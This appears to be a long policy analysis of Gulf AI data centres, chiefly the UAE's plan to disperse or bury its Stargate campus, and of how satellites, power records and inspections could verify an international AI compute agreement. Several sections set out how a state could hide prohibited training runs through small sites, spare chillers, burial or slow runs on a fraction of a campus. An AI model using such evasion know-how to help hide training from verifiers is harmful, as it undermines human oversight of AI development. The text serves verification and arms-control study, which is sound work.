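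The headline of Stan (2026), *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*, presents the plan as settled, although the article notes that it is unconfirmed. The headline also refers to the wrong part of the project, because $30 billion is the cost of the first phase, which Reuters' sources expect to stay together.

In late October EconoTimes still described a 5 GW campus, and no final plan appears to have become public since. State-backed companies took steps to protect their workers and kept building the Abu Dhabi campus during the war, according to the Saudi business newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah (*مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب*, 2026). The newspaper also reported that Humain considered its own plans for more than 6 GW to be on schedule.

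### Easy to check, easy to hit

A large, fixed site full of distinctive equipment is easy to identify from orbit. Its cooling units and substation help inspectors estimate its power in megawatts, but they also help attackers choose targets. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, warns that concentrated digital infrastructure creates chokepoints that adversaries can locate and strike. Dennis Murphy, a researcher at Georgia Tech quoted by Small Wars Journal, described commercial data centres as "large, relatively fragile" and without air defences of their own.

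A government can therefore have good reasons to disperse or bury its data centres without wanting to evade an agreement. In the UAE, the evidence suggests that the motive is defence. The review began after the attacks, and the first phase is staying at a site that Iran has shown on video. *UAE infrastructure moves underground* (Warner, 2026) reports that the government is also considering underground construction for parts of Dubai's new main airport, which has nothing to do with AI limits.

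Satellite images don't show why a site was built, and motives can change. If the UAE dispersed its computing sites for protection, the network would be just as hard to monitor as one built for concealment. Observers would misjudge a country under attack if they treated every dispersed site as suspicious, but they could miss a real violation if they accepted defence as a full explanation.

Dispersal is also an imperfect defence. Iran hit two of the AWS zones in one night, even though they were separate. All of the UAE is within range of Iranian drones, so spreading out the buildings only limits how much a single strike can destroy. At Epoch AI's estimate of about $38 billion per gigawatt, a 200 MW site is still worth about $7.6 billion.

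Defending more sites also takes more interceptors. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, lists the depletion of air-defence stocks among Iran's gains from such strikes. This gives the UAE a reason to choose a few well-defended sites over dozens of small ones.

### Spreading 5 GW over many sites

If the UAE divided the 5 GW equally among 25 sites, each would have 200 MW, twice the capacity of Ajman. If the 1 GW first phase stayed together, the remaining 4 GW would make 20 such sites, or 21 in all. Each would be well above the 50 to 100 MW at which the Federation of American Scientists starts to class a data centre as hyperscale. An analyst who knew where to look could still recognise each site by its cooling equipment and generators.

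The table compares four layouts. It assumes a peak PUE of 1.3 and, for every layout except the campus, 1,000 square metres of ground per megawatt, as at Ajman. The image costs use the lowest price of $15 per square kilometre and a common minimum order of 25 square kilometres per site. The hours are hypothetical. They assume two hours per site to obtain and compare a new image, plus half an hour per building to count the equipment.

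| Layout | Supply per site | Sentinel-2 pixels per site | Images for one check | Analyst hours for one check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One campus of 5 GW (50 buildings) | 6.5 GW | 260,000 | $390 | 27 |
| 25 sites of 200 MW (50 buildings) | 260 MW | 2,000 | $9,375 | 75 |
| 100 sites of 50 MW (100 buildings) | 65 MW | 500 | $37,500 | 250 |
| 500 sites of 10 MW (500 buildings) | 13 MW | 100 | $187,500 | 1,250 |

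Splitting the campus into 25 sites multiplies the cost of images by 24, but the work only about triples because the number of buildings stays the same. One analyst could check all 25 sites every month in about half their working time. Monthly images would cost less than $115,000 a year at the lowest price, which is trivial for a government but a serious expense for a small research group.

Finding the sites is much harder than monitoring them. An analyst would need 25 leads instead of one, in a country where owners now have good reason not to disclose locations. A single set of high-resolution images of the whole UAE, about 84,000 square kilometres, would cost at least $1.25 million. Free Sentinel-2 images could show every large new clearing, but most would be for other uses, such as housing or warehouses. Software might one day sort through them, though the Federation of American Scientists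 regards automatic detection of data centres as still mainly a concept.

Suppose an analyst has a 95 per cent chance of finding any given 200 MW site, and that each search is independent of the others. The chance of finding all 25 is:

0.95²⁵ = 0.28, or 28 per cent

On average the analyst would miss 1.25 sites, or 250 MW. A 5 per cent chance of missing a single 5 GW campus gives the same average. But the analyst would almost certainly find the single campus and would probably miss at least one of the 25 sites, though the missed sites would very rarely add up to 1 GW or more. In practice the searches wouldn't be independent, because an analyst who failed to recognise a plain design at one site could fail to recognise it at every site.

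Below 50 MW, even a confirmed location may not help an observer. A 10 MW site at Ajman's density occupies a square 100 metres on a side, about the size of a supermarket and its car park. It needs only half a dozen 2 MW chillers, and a large Gulf shopping mall can need more cooling than that. An ordinary distribution cable can carry its 13 MW of power, so it doesn't need its own transmission line or large substation.

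Scher and Thiergart warn that several groups of about 5,000 chips could carry out a large training run together, so verifiers may have to monitor relatively small data centres. At the 2.09 kilowatts per chip used for Abilene, 5,000 chips need about 10 MW of IT power, a fifth or less of the size at which satellite images become reliable. This is one reason they prefer tracking chips to searching for buildings.

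Nothing suggests that the UAE is planning hundreds of 10 MW sites, though Reuters' sources did not say how large the new sites would be. Hundreds of sites that small would be expensive to connect and staff. Outside analysts could track a network of about 20 large sites with extra work, but not one with hundreds of small sites.

### Hardening a site that stays put

Protective changes to the first phase would not hide its location or size. The servers are already indoors, so thicker walls or a concrete roof would hide nothing that an analyst could otherwise see from above. A jammer that disrupts a drone's navigation has no effect on an optical camera in orbit.

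Backup equipment would cause more trouble. Suppose a 100 MW building needs 60 chillers of 2 MW each, and the owner installs half as many again in case an attack destroys some. An analyst who counts 90 and uses the usual cooling overhead of 1.2 would get:

90 × 2 MW ÷ 1.2 = 150 MW of IT power

The estimate would be 50 per cent too high, and the same would happen to one based on generators. Separate banks of chillers at opposite ends of a building might suggest that some are spare, but an image can't confirm it. A cooling estimate at a hardened site is therefore best treated as an upper limit. Night thermal images would help a little if the spare chillers stayed cold for months, but not if the operator ran all the chillers at part load or in rotation.

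Shields over the cooling units could interfere with counting more directly. They would have to let a great deal of air through, so they would probably be screens rather than solid roofs, but even a screen could blur small fans in an image with 30-centimetre resolution. Images taken before the shields were added would then be the best record of what is underneath.

### What burial hides and what it leaves

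An underground hall has no visible roof, foundations or walls. Analysts therefore can't measure its floor area, which is a useful check on other estimates, or use it to infer how many rows of racks the hall contains. Once the digging stops, it is hard to tell whether the interior is finished.

The excavation is hard to miss in satellite images. Suppose the halls for 200 MW have 100,000 square metres of floor, half the ground that two Ajman sites would cover, and are 10 metres high. Builders would have to remove 1 million cubic metres of rock. Broken rock takes up about 50% more space than solid rock, so a heap 10 metres high would cover 150,000 square metres, or 1,500 pixels in a free Sentinel-2 image. In flat desert, builders usually dig a pit, build inside it and cover the result, which leaves the whole floor plan exposed for months.

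Analysts would see less of a campus built inside a mountain, but they would have a smaller area to search, because most of the UAE is flat and the ranges that Reuters mentioned run through parts of the north and north-east. The standard signs of tunnelling are new roads that end at a rock face, tunnel entrances and growing heaps of rock. Independent analysts tracked the heaps outside the tunnels at North Korea's nuclear test site for years. A heap does not prove that a campus is being built underground, since quarries, road tunnels and water projects produce some of the same signs. Tunnelling may also leave no heap, because contractors often reuse excavated rock elsewhere.

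Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Fordow, inside a mountain near Qom, is the best-known precedent. Its existence became public in September 2009. Two months later the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, reported that commercial satellite images showed construction there between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006. The images had been in the archives for years, but people outside government didn't know what they meant, and the explanation came from other intelligence.

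Radar interferometry can also provide signs of tunnelling. It compares the echoes from two satellite passes to measure ground movements of a few millimetres. Engineers have used it to map ground settling above new railway tunnels in London. It works best over soft ground and shallow tunnels. Hard rock above a deep hall may hardly move, so detecting no movement would not rule out a tunnel.

A data centre differs from Fordow in how much power it uses. An enrichment plant of that size needs at most a few megawatts, but 200 MW of IT power requires a supply of about 260 MW, and nearly all of it turns into heat. Rock can't absorb that for long. A cube of rock 100 metres on each side would warm by about 10 °C a day:

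260 MW × 86,400 seconds ÷ (1 million m³ × 2.2 megajoules per m³ per °C) ≈ 10 °C

The heat then has to be removed, which would take nearly 20,000 cubic metres of air a second if the air warms by 12 °C. At 10 metres a second, that flow needs about 2,000 square metres of openings for the outgoing air and as much again for the incoming air. Water that warms by 10 °C can carry the same heat at about 6 cubic metres a second. The owner of a large buried hall would therefore probably pipe warm water to chillers in the open, where an analyst could count them in the usual way.

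Those chillers would also remain exposed to attack. Burial protects the chips and data much better than the service. In March, structural damage, damage to the power supply and water from firefighting all helped put AWS out of action. A buried site's power lines would also have to surface nearby, although the final stretch could run underground.

A small buried facility would be harder to identify. The mountain sites Reuters described were for sensitive data, such as the military's, and storing data takes far less power than running a large AI cluster. If such a site used 5 MW, its cooling equipment would look like that of an ordinary public building, and analysts would have little evidence beyond the tunnelling.

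### Which methods lose most

The ratings compare each design with a single open campus whose location analysts already know. They assume that buried halls are large and have their chillers outside.

| Method | 25 sites of 200 MW | Many sites below 50 MW | Hardened campus | Large underground halls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the site | Much weaker | Very weak | Unchanged | Weaker once digging ends |
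| Following construction | Slower, still good | Weak | Nearly unchanged | Good during digging, then poor |
| Counting cooling equipment | Nearly unchanged | Weak | Overestimates | Slightly weaker |
| Tracing local power supply | Nearly unchanged | Weak | Overestimates | Slightly weaker |
| Night thermal images | More images needed | Weak | Slightly weaker | Slightly weaker |
| National electricity totals | Nearly unchanged | Nearly unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |

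National electricity figures lose the least value as evidence because total demand hardly depends on the layout. But an analyst would have to add up more forecasts, since EWEC plans mainly for Abu Dhabi, while Dubai and the northern emirates have their own utilities.

The totals could also reveal a large gap in a list of sites. If an analyst had found 20 sites of 200 MW and the government said it had 5 GW running, the five missing sites would need 1.3 GW, almost 4 per cent of last August's peak demand. Unexplained growth on that scale would be worth investigating, but a single missing site would be too small to stand out.

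Dispersal does little to prevent large training runs. Signals take about 4 milliseconds to travel 400 kilometres through optical fibre and back, a small part of a training cycle that lasts about a second. Moving enough data between the sites is harder, but developers are getting better at training with slower links. A verifier using power meters would need one at each of the 25 sites and would have to compare the readings, since a run spread over all of them might make up only a small part of the load at each.

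## Whether a few large sites help states check an agreement

A country that puts most of its AI chips on one campus gives other governments fewer places to watch. How much this helps them check an AI agreement depends on what the agreement limits, because satellites show buildings and cooling equipment far better than they show computing. The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem when they had to check missile limits by observing each other's bases from orbit.

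### What satellites could check in the missile treaties

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 allowed the United States and the Soviet Union two missile-defence sites each, and a later protocol cut this to one. The treaty did not provide for inspectors. Each side relied on its national technical means, mainly satellites, to count the other's launchers and find its large radars. Both promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide things from them. The SALT I agreement of the same year, which froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles, contained the same promises.

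The method exposed one serious violation. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only along the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards, to limit their use for a national missile defence. In 1983 American satellites found the Soviet Union building a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk, hundreds of kilometres inside Siberia. Soviet officials said it was for tracking spacecraft and admitted the violation only in 1989. The images showed the radar's location and direction, which the treaty restricted, though they could not settle its purpose.

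START, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, limited each to 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers carrying 6,000 warheads. Each side could count the other's silos, submarines and bombers by satellite, but not the warheads inside a missile. The negotiators therefore assigned each type of missile a fixed number of warheads and let inspectors check a sample. The two sides also exchanged coordinates and site diagrams, and displayed mobile launchers in the open on request. Inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft AI treaty with notes on its precedents.

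Missile silos were well suited to satellite monitoring because they are large, fixed and slow to build, and have only one use. Nobody had to look inside them, because SALT I limited launchers rather than missiles, so an empty silo counted the same as a full one. Desert silos are especially easy to find. In 2021, researchers at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies used commercial images to find about 120 under construction in western China.

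Governments also left out rules they could not check. The test-ban treaty of 1963 prohibited nuclear explosions in the air, in space and under water but allowed them underground, where they were hard to detect.

### Where a data centre differs from a silo

A gigawatt campus is large, fixed and slow to build, but a satellite can't show whether its chips are training a model or serving users.

START's method of assigning a fixed number of warheads to each missile type would also work less well for computing. An agreement could assign each 100 MW building a fixed amount of computing, but the figure would soon be out of date, as the tenfold range among Google's Omaha buildings shows.

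A prohibited training run can also take place in days, on chips that the owner installed legally, whereas a state that wants an extra silo has to dig and pour concrete for a year or more under the other side's satellites.

Scher and colleagues of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, copy the two ABM promises into their draft. The promise not to conceal could cause disputes because the draft omits the ABM Treaty's exception for existing construction practices. A country that moved data halls underground after an air attack, as the UAE is considering, could be accused of deliberate concealment. The promise not to interfere protects only satellites that governments use for verification. It would not have stopped American companies from withholding their images of the Gulf in 2026.

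### The case for a few large sites

The draft agreement shows how far governments could go in concentrating chips at fewer sites. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans AI training above 10²⁴ operations and monitors runs above 10²². Every group of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s would have to be in a facility that the host country has declared. Large data centres could stay where they are and keep their present owners, but clusters of fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to move into shared facilities. The coalition's technical body could order a country to reduce its number of sites further. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for any of this.

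Fewer sites would make inspection much easier. The American nuclear regulator stations two resident inspectors at each commercial power plant. At the same rate, 25 data centres would need 50 inspectors. A single 5 GW campus would need more than two, but they could share an office and secure equipment, and they would have only a few gates to watch.

Inspectors can check what passes through a site's gates. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could weigh vehicles leaving former missile factories and x-ray some of them, without entering the factories. At a data centre's gates, they could count server racks. The first phase of Stargate UAE might hold about 100,000 chips, which would fill roughly 1,400 racks at 72 chips each. An owner would struggle to remove that many unnoticed. The draft also requires each country to list its chips by type, number and location, update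 the list every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving any.

A large campus also gives early warning. Stargate UAE's first two buildings are projected to open about 18 months after the start of land clearing. If observers needed three months to notice the clearing and work out its purpose, other governments would still have 15 months to ask questions or object. But this warning applies only to new buildings, and refitting the first two with chips as dense as Epoch AI expects in the later phases would add 75 per cent more computing without any land clearing.

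The best argument for concentrating large clusters at a few sites is legal. If an agreement requires every large cluster to be at a declared site, any large cluster elsewhere is a violation, whatever it is doing. Inspectors then only have to show that the chips are there, which is much easier than proving that somebody trained a model on them. START similarly banned long-range missiles from space-launch sites, where observers could have confused them with ordinary rockets.

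This advantage comes from a rule that covers all chips, and building a big campus does not create such a rule. Khazna had 24 other data centres in the UAE by late 2024, and nothing in the campus plans requires Khazna to move the chips in those centres to the campus. The Gulf projects may also make an agreement harder to reach. Scher and Thiergart argue that centralising computing helps because fewer governments then have to take part in verification, and they suggest export controls as one way to centralise it. American chip sales to Abu Dhabi and Riyadh instead add two governments that would have to take part.

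Concentration also makes it easier to disable a country's computing, which Scher and colleagues count as a benefit. Their draft agreement permits military attacks on chips as a last resort against a state that is violating it. That provision would be difficult to offer the UAE, which is considering spreading out its campus because Iran has threatened to destroy it.

### Sites that nobody has declared

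*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Governments have to check that declared computing follows the rules and that nobody is doing undeclared large-scale computing. Undeclared computing could be at a hidden data centre or at a known one whose owner keeps incomplete records. A short list of large campuses makes the known sites easier to check but does little to reveal hidden ones.

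Public records can miss much of the world's AI computing even when few owners are trying to hide it. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46 per cent of the total, with a 90 per cent interval of 30 to 79 per cent. It makes this estimate by comparing the computing at the sites it knows with the total from its data on chip sales. Sales records can therefore show that computing is missing from a list even when satellite images can't show where it is.

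If power is divided in the same proportions as computing, the 15.1 GW of IT power in the database implies about 18 GW outside it, with a range of 4 to 35 GW. The true figure is probably higher, since many of the missing sites are older and use more power for the same computing. Most of this capacity isn't secret, and its owners would presumably declare it under an agreement. Intelligence agencies also know of sites that aren't in a public database. But an undeclared site would be much harder to notice among so many ordinary ones.

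Scher and colleagues rate satellite and aerial images as very useful for finding clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, somewhat useful at 1,000, and of no use at 100 or below. The table adds the IT power each cluster would need at the density Epoch AI assumes for the first phase of Stargate UAE. It also shows how long a training run would take at 35 per cent utilisation, which is the share of their theoretical maximum operations that the chips perform.

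| Cluster, in H100-equivalents | IT power | Satellites, as rated in the draft | Time for 10²⁴ operations | Time for 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 79 MW | Very useful | 4 hours | 17 days |
| 10,000 | 7.9 MW | Very useful | 1.7 days | 5.5 months |
| 1,000 | 0.8 MW | Somewhat useful | 17 days | 4.6 years |
| 100 | 79 kW | No use | 5.5 months | 46 years |
| 16 | 13 kW | No use | 2.9 years | 290 years |

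The rating for a cluster of 10,000 chips seems too optimistic for images alone. A cluster of that size would need about 8 MW with these chips, or only 5 MW at the average density projected for the full 1 GW cluster, and analysts without a lead can miss far larger sites. An intelligence agency that already had an address from an informant or a shipping record could do much better, and the draft's rating may be meant for that case.

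A training run can also be split across small clusters. Scher and Thiergart argue that a state determined to break an agreement could afford to split one across 20 data centres of 5,000 H100s each, even if doing so added 30 per cent to the cost. Each of the 20 sites would need about 6 MW, and around 500 data centres worldwide already have a capacity of more than 10 MW. Most data-centre power goes to work other than AI, so inspectors who visited every site of that size would spend most of their time at places with no AI chips.

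Unexplained power use would be hard to find in the Gulf. Scher and colleagues suggest inspecting sites that use a lot of electricity, such as aluminium smelters and desalination plants, to make sure nobody has turned one into a data centre. The Gulf states have many such plants, and an extra 6 MW would be hard to notice at most of them.

Supply records also have gaps. The draft estimates that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. If that is right, some countries could enter an agreement with large stocks of chips that no export licence covers.

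Inspectors could visit a suspicious site, but the draft limits each country to 20 of these challenge inspections a year. Inspecting 100 plausible sites found by satellite in one country would therefore take five years. Each inspection also needs the consent of every member of the coalition's executive council, which at first would be the United States and China. Either could block a visit to its own territory, but the UAE could not because it would have no seat.

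### How little of a campus a large training run needs

A training run of 10²⁶ operations is a common threshold in AI regulation. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, uses it, for example. The first 200 MW of Stargate UAE would reach it quickly. Epoch AI expects the two buildings to hold 253,000 H100-equivalents, and each can perform 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers. At 35 per cent utilisation:

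253,000 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 = 1.75 × 10²⁰ operations per second

10²⁶ ÷ (1.75 × 10²⁰) = 571,000 seconds, or 6.6 days

An operator could therefore complete the run in about a week. A run at the draft agreement's limit of 10²⁴ operations would take about 95 minutes. A satellite that passes twice a day could miss this shorter run entirely, even if its images could show what the chips were doing.

The operator could also do the work slowly on a small part of the site. Over 90 days, the same run needs:

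200 MW × 6.6 days ÷ 90 days = 14.7 MW of IT power

That is 7 per cent of the first phase, or about 18,600 H100-equivalents. A change that small would fall well within the normal variation in a site's power use. In the full 1 GW cluster, the run would use less than 1 per cent of the computing capacity. Even an accurate record of the whole campus's power use would not show whether the run had taken place.

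The result depends on the assumptions, though not enough to make such a run easy to detect:

- At 50 per cent utilisation, the figure used in the draft agreement, the 90-day run needs about 10 MW.
- With 16-bit numbers, which take these chips about twice as long to process, it needs about 29 MW.
- With the denser chips of the later phases, it needs between 8 and 9 MW.
- Over a full year on the first-phase chips, it needs 3.6 MW.

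The same run could take place at a separate 15 MW site, which satellites alone would be unlikely to reveal. The 100,000 smuggled H100s in the lower estimate would be enough for five such runs at once.

Developers can now train very capable models within this limit. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ operations (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said some of these models advanced the frontier (IT之家, 2026, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*), and warned that a threshold of 10²⁶ alone would miss some capable models. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers. The first phase of Stargate UAE could complete a run of that size in 16 hours, and a 1.5 MW facility could do so in 90 days.

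The disclosure started an argument about whether agreements based on computing can still work. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, called it "really bad news" for most of the proposals. One of them, Plan A, would make advances in training methods public, assuming that governments were monitoring every cluster large enough to exploit them. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" does not rule out that Anthropic's strongest models used more computing. Nesov supposed that Claude Fable 5.0 might have taken 3 × 10²⁶ operations with 16-bit numbers, and that newer methods could reduce this to about 10²⁶.

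Under these assumptions, a training run at Nesov's higher figure would need 88 MW for 90 days, and one at the lower figure would need 29 MW for the same period. Satellites have a fair chance of helping to find an undeclared 88 MW site, but a much lower chance at 29 MW. Nesov's figures are guesses, and Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, so other developers may need more computing. The disclosure therefore weakens the case for relying on satellites to find secret training sites, but it does not show that every dangerous model could be trained at a small site.

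The problem should get worse with time. Scher and Thiergart cite estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of about three each year, and that chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year. If both trends continued, the power needed would fall by a factor of about 4.8 a year. A model that needs 15 MW for 90 days of training today would need about 3 MW in a year and about 0.6 MW in two. The draft agreement therefore also restricts research into better training methods and more efficient chips, but satellites could not help enforce that rule.

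AI companies are also discussing limits based on a model's ability instead of the computing used to train it. Kaplan was responding to a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that developers pace themselves partly by pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. This could catch a capable model that took little computing to train, but it leaves out what the model gains from later reinforcement learning. Outsiders would need access to the model or trustworthy test results to check such a limit.

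### Which rules an outsider could check

The table covers five rules that an agreement might apply to data centres, plus the requirement to declare the centres. It assumes that observers can buy or take recent optical and thermal images.

| Rule | What remote observation can settle | What needs access or records |
|---|---|---|
| No new construction | Whether large new buildings are going up | Changes inside existing buildings |
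| Cap on a site's power | Large breaches, such as an extra 100 MW building | Small breaches and actual use |
| Complete shutdown | Whether the cooling stays off for many nights | Whether the chips are still there |
| Cap on training runs | Almost nothing | What the chips are computing |
| Limit on who uses a site | Almost nothing | The identity of customers |
| All large clusters declared | Some undeclared sites of about 50 MW or more | Smaller sites and existing stocks of chips |

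**A halt to new construction** is the closest equivalent to a limit on missile silos. Observers could check the known campuses every month with free images. The main difficulty is that a data centre can look like a warehouse for the first year of construction. The draft agreement gives a government five days to explain an activity that worries another member, which is short compared with the time construction takes. The rule would have to specify whether owners may finish buildings already started and replace old chips.

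**A cap on power** is harder to check because estimates from cooling equipment can easily be wrong by a factor of 1.4. If the cap were 200 MW, observers could be fairly confident of a breach only when their estimate passed 280 MW. Negotiators could borrow START's solution and assign each type of chiller a fixed capacity. Both sides could then check compliance by counting chillers, even if the assigned capacities were slightly wrong. Owners with many spare chillers would object. Electricity meters on the grid connections and generators would measure power more accurately and reveal little about the work inside.

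A complete shutdown is easier to check than a partial one, since any sustained heat would need an explanation. Suppose the two buildings at Stargate UAE have 120 chillers of 2 MW each. With the usual cooling overhead of 1.2, a 15 MW training run would need at least nine of them, and thermal images taken at night could show a warm row among cold ones. But cold chillers don't show that the chips are still in the building. The draft calls for inspectors or other approved monitoring to confirm continuously that the chips are off. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors nuclear sites in a similar way, with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals.

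Checking **a cap on training runs** requires equipment inside the site. In their power-meter study, Kimpson and colleagues detected training that made up a fifth of the simulated AI load, but a 15 MW run would be only 7 per cent of the first phase at full load. A meter on each hall would help. If the halls have the same 5 MW design as Ajman's, the run would fill three of them and dominate their meter readings. Spreading the run over more halls would again make it harder to detect.

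Inspectors could also make training impractical by limiting the connections between chips. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and slow links to everything else. The slow links could carry users' questions and answers but not the much larger amounts of data chips exchange in ordinary training. Scher and Thiergart think this would take only minor changes to existing technology, although inspectors would need physical access to install and guard the links. Slow links might not stop reinforcement learning that consists mostly of generating answers.

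The American and Emirati governments have already **restricted who may use** the Abu Dhabi campus. Customers use the chips over a network, so they need not visit the building. Epoch AI says that even a perfect physical analysis may not reveal who uses a data centre, because rental deals are often secret. Checking this restriction requires contracts, account records and interviews with staff.

Satellites therefore have a limited place in the main proposals for verification. The Federation of American Scientists recommends them as one layer among several. Baker and colleagues, who drew on 18 expert interviews, list satellite images among the "less robust" supplements to six main methods:

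- security features built into AI chips
- devices that record the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure power use and similar signals
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

The three technical methods still have serious unsolved problems, and Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade these methods until research advances. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need much less preparation, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. They may work better for a large campus, which takes thousands of people to build and run, than for a secret 15 MW site, which would need far fewer.

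Most of the Gulf capacity is still unbuilt, so owners could design it to make future inspections easier. The International Atomic Energy Agency publishes guidance on designing nuclear facilities so that inspectors can monitor them at lower cost. For a data centre, this might mean a separate power meter for each hall, a small number of gates, and space beside the network equipment for monitoring devices. Owners could add these to a new building fairly cheaply, but fitting them later might mean shutting down halls that customers are using.
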